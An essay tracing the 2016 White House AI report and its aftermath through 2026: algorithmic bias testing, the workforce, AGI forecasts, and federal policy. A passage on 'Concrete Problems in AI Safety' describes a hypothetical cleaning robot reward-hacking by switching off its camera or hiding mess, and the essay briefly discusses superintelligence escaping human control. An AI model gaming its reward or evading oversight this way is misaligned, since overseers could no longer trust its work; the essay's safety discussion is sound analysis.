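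The National Science and Technology Council report argues that software can discriminate even if its developers are not prejudiced. It uses an example from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, in which an online service wants to find accounts with false names. People who make up a name often choose something fanciful, so a first name that occurs only once in the data is more likely to be false. A model will learn that rule because it works well for most of the population.

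Now suppose that the data cover 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 belong to an ethnic minority with its own first names. If one in a thousand people in each group has a particular name, the majority's name will appear about 99 times and the minority's about once. The model will treat the minority name as suspicious, and the service may cancel a real person's account. This happens because the minority is small, even though nobody intended it and the data represent the population accurately. Hardt also pointed out that models usually become more accurate with more examples, so they may make more mistakes about a group that supplies fewer of them.

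Good intentions can't prevent errors like these, so the report emphasizes testing. In Pittsburgh, Andrew Moore, Carnegie Mellon's dean of computer science, advised developers to list many bad outcomes and create specialized tests for them. One photo-captioning system was accurate on a high percentage of photos overall but labeled some close-ups of dark-skinned faces "gorilla". Its developers needed to test faces separately, because the overall average hid the problem.

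The subcommittee asked federal agencies to verify that any system used for important decisions about individuals is effective and fair. It also asked agencies that fund such systems in states and cities to review their grant terms to ensure that the products are transparent enough and backed by evidence of effectiveness and fairness. But it didn't define fairness or say how much evidence would be enough.

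Crawford and Calo, who had helped organize the workshops, argued in *Nature* that October that researchers had no agreed methods for measuring the lasting effects of these systems on the people who live with them. For example, testing a risk score before a court adopts it won't show how ten years of its use affects a neighborhood. The White House doesn't appear to have replied.

### The cleaning robot

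The Pittsburgh workshop dealt with safety, especially in machines that act in the physical world. Several speakers referred to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues published a week earlier. Amodei also spoke at the workshop. The paper uses a hypothetical cleaning robot to illustrate what could go wrong.

The 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses a cleaning robot to illustrate how AI systems can cause accidents. The robot might knock over a vase to clean faster. If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, it might switch off its camera or cover the mess with something it can't see through. Researchers call this "reward hacking", since the robot earns the reward without doing the job. The robot also has to learn that a stray candy wrapper is trash and a stray phone isn't, although people can't check everything it throws away. It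 should try out new ways of mopping, but never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Habits that were fine on the factory floor where it trained could be dangerous in an office.

The designers in these cases have left out something a person would take for granted. They can't fix this by listing everything the robot must not do, because a real building will always contain situations nobody thought of.

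The report proposed building a field of AI safety engineering. Designers of aircraft and power plants already know how to make a "safety case", a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. Other branches of engineering began as crafts and developed rigorous methods later, and the subcommittee hoped AI would too.

The transfer would be slow at best. An engineer can calculate the load a wing will bear before the plane flies, but nobody could predict from a trained model's millions of parameters how it would behave in a new setting. The recommendation was also only that AI and safety professionals work together, and it came with no funding.

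The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of very advanced AI, nonetheless called the White House report "very promising" in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), and singled out its support for research on longer-term capabilities. The White House was otherwise calm about such risks in the report because it thought General AI was at least decades away.

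Smith sounded less calm after she left office. At a November 2017 conference covered in *Former U.S. CTO* (Shen, 2017), she said that the "robot apocalypse" Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had warned about "could happen". She proposed broadening participation and thinking harder about "what values we want", though she admitted that even this might not work. Her proposal would help people decide what AI should be for, but it would do little about the cleaning robot, since a diverse team can write a faulty reward as easily as any other.

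### The AI workforce

Smith's earlier themes appear most directly in the report's pages on the workforce. They present Computer Science for All as preparation for an AI-driven economy and as a way to teach citizens enough about data to join debates about AI. They also show that AI research was even more male than computing in general. Women made up 13.7 percent of participants at the 2015 NIPS conference, one of the largest in the field, compared with 18 percent of computer science graduates. Textio, which sells software for writing job ads, analyzed 78,768 engineering listings and found that those in machine intelligence were slanted toward men more than twice as strongly as those in any other sector.

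Many people who answered the request for comments argued that a more diverse workforce would produce less biased AI. That is plausible for the photo captions, where someone had to think to check for the error. It is less convincing for Hardt's false names, because that bias comes from the size of the group and would arise regardless of who wrote the code. The subcommittee called for more research on the question. Recommendation 14 was similarly modest and called for NSTC bodies to study how to increase the size, quality and diversity of the AI workforce.

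### The research plan and the economic report

The *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* came out on the same day as the October report. Popular Science's *The White House Sizes Up The Future Of Artificial Intelligence* describes it as a guide to future federal spending on AI research. The plan's seven priorities included long-term research, safety, ethical and legal questions, shared data sets and ways for people and AI to work together.

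The government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015. The October report argued for more because companies neglect basic research when they can't keep most of the benefits. Jason Furman, who chaired the president's Council of Economic Advisers, told the New York workshop that his biggest worry about AI was that there wasn't enough of it. Hager and Drobnis (2017), in *White House Report on AI, Automation, and the Economy*, asked whether AI research would serve the common good or be bought up by the private sector.

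Only one of the October report's 23 recommendations had a deadline. It called for a study of automation and jobs by the end of the year, and the White House published *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016) on December 20. Smith signed it with Furman, Holdren, Cecilia Muñoz of the Domestic Policy Council and Jeff Zients of the National Economic Council. Nextgov's *This is the Job-Killer the Trump Team Should Worry About* (2017) names Lyons as a co-author of the report. She said that work on the October report had convinced the staff that jobs needed separate treatment.

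The December report drew on research by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, as the Oxford Martin School (2016), where both worked, pointed out. They had estimated that 47 percent of US jobs were at risk from automation over a decade or two. Other economists, who looked at the separate tasks within each job, put the figure at 9 percent. The White House didn't choose between the two estimates, but it was more confident in the finding, which Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, summarized, that the threatened jobs were concentrated among lower-paid workers. The report recommended investing in AI, training people for new kinds of work, and giving more help to those who lost their jobs. The training continued what TechHire had begun, but much of the rest, such as stronger unemployment insurance, needed action by Congress.

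The blog emptywheel's *The Future of Work Part 2* (2016) criticized the report for "weak wording and plenty of caveats", which it considered typical of a committee, though it found some useful points. The criticism is fair about the forecasts, but the report also urged "aggressive policy action". Lyons's interview with Nextgov in March 2017 helps explain the caution. She said that governments had tested few remedies, and that an experiment that suited Finland, which had just begun a trial of basic income, might not suit the United States. She and her colleagues had written the report as a "layup" for the incoming administration to finish.

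## What became of the AI forecast and recommendations after January 2017

In the opening letter of the October 2016 report, Smith and Holdren forecast that machines were "very unlikely" to show broadly applicable intelligence equal to or above that of humans within 20 years, or by October 2036. But they expected machines to overtake people at a growing number of specific tasks.

### The forecast after ten years

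The report distinguished Narrow AI, built for one kind of task, from General AI, a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. The National Science and Technology Council committee that reviewed the report agreed with what it took to be the consensus of private-sector experts, that General AI was at least decades away. Past predictions gave the committee reason for caution. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, predicted in 1957 that computers would beat people at chess within a decade, but it took 40 years. The council also cited a review of 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012, most of which had put General AI no more than 20 years away.

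The letter's claim that General AI was "very unlikely" by 2036 is hard to reconcile with a survey cited in the same report, in which half the AI researchers who answered thought it at least 50 percent likely by 2040. The survey, which Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom published in 2014, had a weak sample, since fewer than a third of the people invited replied and many of those were attending conferences on General AI. That was a reason to discount it, but the subcommittee only called such predictions "highly uncertain", and that uncertainty should have made the letter less confident too.

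Nobody can judge the forecast until 2036, but few people who follow the field closely would make it today. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gives a 65 percent chance of "Minimal AGI", a less demanding standard than the report's General AI, before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, expects a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, which is much closer to the report's General AI, within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026).

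Both men work for a company that sells AI, so a skeptic's forecast is a more useful comparison. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. He gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Even by his estimates, human-level AI by 2036 is a serious possibility.

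### Three signs that General AI might be near

At the workshops, officials asked how the government could recognize that General AI was approaching. Some researchers expected Narrow AI to take on broader and less structured work until one system could do most things. Their example was a robot that could do all the routine jobs of cleaning a house as well as a person. By late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and a single model can also draft documents, search the web and operate other programs. This sign has therefore appeared in software, but robots have progressed much more slowly and do not yet match people at housework.

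Others said to watch for a single method replacing many. In 2016, translation, image recognition and game playing relied on largely separate techniques. Google researchers published the transformer, a neural network design, in June 2017, five months after Smith left office, and models based on it now handle text, images, sound and computer code. Older methods survive partly as tools for these models. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), in Understanding AI, described how Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a conventional program checks every step.

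The most commonly cited technical challenge was transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned from one task to quite different ones. The subcommittee imagined a model trained to translate English into Spanish that could then quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian. Ordinary chatbots could do all of this by 2023, but their developers had trained them on text in all of those languages, a head start the subcommittee didn't foresee. Hassabis's proposed test for AGI removes that advantage, because a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 would have to derive general relativity. The Riemann proof is also good evidence that a system can go beyond its training data, since nobody had a proof to train on.

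The list was a good one, and the second and third signs on it had appeared by 2023.

### Would the policy have been the same?

The subcommittee also considered what might follow General AI. A sufficiently capable system could design a better one, which could do the same in turn, until machines were far beyond human understanding or control. The NSTC committee thought this possibility should have little effect on current policy, because the right policies for the near and medium term were "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears were justified. It said officials should deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems and fund some research on longer-term capabilities.

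The argument holds only if the same policies really are best in either case. If they are, the government can adopt them without first settling how likely superintelligence is.

For that to be true, superintelligence has to be a long way off, because officials would have time to start with self-driving cars and work up if they had 30 years, but not if they had five. The techniques that make today's systems safe also have to keep working on much more capable ones, and the accidents along the way have to be small enough to learn from. The FAA's drone rules rested on the same assumption about accidents, which is sensible for machines that weigh less than 55 pounds.

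Some policies clearly depend on how seriously someone takes the danger. Someone who takes it seriously would want companies to tell the government what their unreleased models can do, and to protect those models from theft. They might also want a legal limit on the computing power used to train a model, or a treaty under which rival countries slow down together. A limit or a treaty mostly delays useful products if the fears are groundless, but if they are justified, waiting is risky because a treaty can take years to negotiate.

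MIRI welcomed the report in October 2016 and quoted this passage at length without disputing it. It also quoted Obama, who had told *Wired* there was "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks" for general intelligence, though he thought people would see it coming decades ahead. The report was progress for MIRI, a small nonprofit, because it respectfully discussed concerns that many AI researchers dismissed.

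Andrew Critch, a MIRI researcher, had already given a good reason to doubt the argument in his response to the request for comments. He wrote that machine learning rewards people who build something and see what happens, whereas security requires a determined search for ways a system could fail. If he was right, practice on today's systems could teach engineers the wrong habits. He wanted work on a theory of superintelligent machines to begin well before anyone built one. MIRI has since moved much further from the White House position and now campaigns for an international halt to the development of more advanced AI.

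Other replies favored the subcommittee. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford listed four research topics ready for funding, and two of them, reward hacking and oversight of systems that people can't constantly check, were also in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Stephen Smith, who replied for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, reported that most AI researchers were skeptical of superintelligence, yet suggested that government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings so people could oversee them. Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce thought fears of rogue AI assumed that machines could become sentient. Those fears don't require sentience, since a cleaning robot could cover up a mess without having feelings. In *Nature* that October, Crawford and Calo made the opposite complaint to MIRI's, that fears about the future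 were distracting researchers from systems already in use.

The argument holds up fairly well as advice for 2016. Nobody could have drafted a sensible limit on training runs before the transformer existed, and a limit would most likely have targeted the wrong kind of system. But the policy made sense only while General AI was distant, and the argument's weakness was that the subcommittee listed signs that General AI was coming without saying what should change once they appeared.

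An executive order of September 29, 2026 made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI in official documents, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). The term, which the subcommittee had reserved for a remote and frightening possibility, now presumably covers translation software.

### The handover

Holdren and Smith's exit memo, published two weeks before Trump's inauguration, named AI as one of 20 "frontiers" for future work, alongside asteroid defense and small satellites. Its paragraph on AI restated the October report's main themes of social good, adaptable regulation, fair and safe systems, a more skilled and diverse workforce, and weapons, but left out General AI and the monitoring of milestones. Their more practical advice was on staffing. They credited the Tech Policy Task Force with starting the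 AI work and urged the next administration to bring such groups into core policymaking bodies such as the National Security Council.

For some months, hardly anyone was in place to act on the recommendations. The Benton Institute's *Is President Trump Eliminating the White House Science and Tech Office?*, a summary of a *New York Times* report, put the CTO's staff under Obama at about 24. By the week of March 27, 2017, Trump had named one person to the office, Michael Kratsios, former chief of staff to the investor Peter Thiel. The comparison is slightly unfair because the first figure covers the whole staff and the second only new appointees. OSTP also had no director. Days earlier, Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin had told Axios that the loss of jobs to AI was 50 to 100 years away and "not even on our radar screen".

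The CTO's post stayed vacant until the Senate confirmed Kratsios in August 2019, but he did much of the job in the meantime. The White House set up a new interagency committee on AI in 2018, and in February 2019 Trump signed an order that told agencies to prioritize AI research. Biden never filled the post, although Alexander Macgillivray, one of Smith's deputies, returned as principal deputy CTO. The Senate confirmed Ethan Klein in 2025, ending a vacancy of nearly five years (Nextgov, *Senate confirms Ethan Klein to be fifth US CTO*, 2025). Klein, who had been an OSTP policy adviser in Trump's first term, still holds the post. His official biography, the Technology Modernization Fund's *Ethan Klein*, lists AI, quantum technology, nuclear energy and biotechnology as areas he works on.

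Kratsios now holds Holdren's old job as director of OSTP. The Senate confirmed him in March 2025 by 74 votes to 25, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tech Aide Who Will Lead AI Policy Wins Senate Confirmation* (2025). But leadership of AI policy has shifted toward the security agencies. In 2016 a deputy CTO co-chaired the government's AI subcommittee. In October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's work on AI.

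### Milestones and reports from companies

Recommendation 10 was that the AI subcommittee report regularly to senior officials on progress toward the milestones and consider reporting to the public. The subcommittee continued into the first Trump administration. Federal agencies published a progress report in 2019, but it covered the research they were funding, not how close AI had come to the milestones. No regular public series on the milestones followed. Outsiders tracked AI progress instead, beginning with Stanford's AI Index, which has published data on AI performance almost every year since 2017.

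The federal government returned to the idea in 2026 in two ways. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of June 2, told security officials to create a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyberattack and defense. The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026). Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists consumers, religious organizations and AI companies among those it will consult, a range that recalls the 2016 workshops. The measurement process is secret and covers one kind of ability, and the Force's report is a single report, so neither is quite what the subcommittee had in mind.

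Recommendation 12 asked companies to keep the government informed of their progress, including milestones they expected to reach soon. Commercial laboratories regularly published their findings in 2016, but the subcommittee warned that competition could make them more secretive and their progress harder to follow. Competition has since made them more secretive.

Following the recommendation was voluntary for seven years, until President Biden made part of it compulsory with an executive order in October 2023. The order required developers to tell the government when they trained models above a very high threshold of computing power, and to share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. In September 2025, California filled some of the gap with a law that requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state.

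The June 2026 order restored a voluntary version. Developers can ask the government whether a new model counts as a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency decides. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this arrangement as the basis for any compulsory license. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reported that an earlier draft allowed 90 days, and quoted Politico's view that the cut was a victory for the industry. Safety advocates were still pleased. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation told NOTUS the order was "an immense shift" from an administration that had rejected AI safety as a concern.

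In September six AI companies signed an accord with Trump, also voluntary, on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Within three weeks the task force took a sterner tone, telling AI laboratories to report incidents and warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

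The subcommittee wanted advance warning, and incident reports cover only what has already gone wrong. The access arrangement in the June order comes closer, but companies can decline to take part. The order lends some support to the 2016 argument about superintelligence, because the Trump administration came to the testing of advanced models through cybersecurity, an ordinary present-day risk. The subcommittee had expected the government to build its capacity in roughly this way, though it took ten years.

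### Testing and research money

Recommendation 16, on checking the effectiveness and fairness of federal systems that make decisions about individuals, has had the most lasting effect of the four. Trump's December 2020 order on trustworthy AI required agencies to list their uses of AI and follow a set of principles. In 2023 GAO, the congressional auditor, found that only five of 20 agencies had given complete information about every use they listed.

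The Office of Management and Budget turned the principles into rules in a March 2024 memo. Agencies had to test any system that affected people's rights or safety under realistic conditions, check it for discrimination, and monitor it afterwards. They had to stop using any system that didn't meet the rules by December 2024, unless the agency's chief AI officer granted a waiver. The second Trump administration replaced the memo in April 2025. The replacement still requires testing before use, impact assessments and human oversight for what it calls "high-impact" AI, but drops the specific duty to find and reduce algorithmic discrimination. This preserved the recommendation's provisions on effectiveness through two changes of party but left those on fairness, which mattered most at the workshops, much weaker.

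Like the recommendation, these rules leave out a county court that buys a risk score with its own money.

Recommendation 13 called for a steady rise in federal and private research spending, with priority for basic and long-term work. The economists cited in the report thought total research spending across all fields was only a quarter to a half of the level best for growth. Federal spending on AI research rose to $1.8 billion in fiscal 2023, more than three times the 2018 figure, according to Stanford's AI Index, although that series isn't comparable with the report's $1.1 billion for 2015. The National Science Foundation began funding a network of AI research institutes in 2020. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created, proposed spending far more, $32 billion a year by 2026, on research outside defense.

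These sums are small compared with private investment in American AI companies, which reached $109 billion in 2024 alone, according to the same index. The subcommittee correctly expected companies to drive most of the progress, but it also expected them to neglect long-term, high-risk research. Some companies did such research anyway. Google developed the transformer, and OpenAI spent years scaling up language models before it had much to sell. Today the case for public money is stronger for work that companies have less reason to share or fund, such as independent safety research. Public funding for that work is modest. A National Science Foundation program on safe learning systems, announced in 2023, had $20 million, some of it from a private foundation.

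### Smith's work on AI since 2017

After leaving the White House, Smith founded shift7, a company that looks for promising answers to social, economic and environmental problems and helps them spread. It calls this "scout and scale", a phrase that also appears in the exit memo's list of methods agencies should adopt. AI is only one of the technologies the company works with.

Smith's closest link to the AI debate is a seat on the advisory board of the Algorithmic Justice League, a group the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini founded in 2016 to expose bias in AI. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' programs for identifying a person's sex from a photograph. None of the programs misclassified more than 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men, but one misclassified 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women. An overall accuracy figure would have hidden the difference,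 as it had with the photo captions in the October report. IBM and Microsoft released improved versions after seeing the results, without any agency ordering them to.
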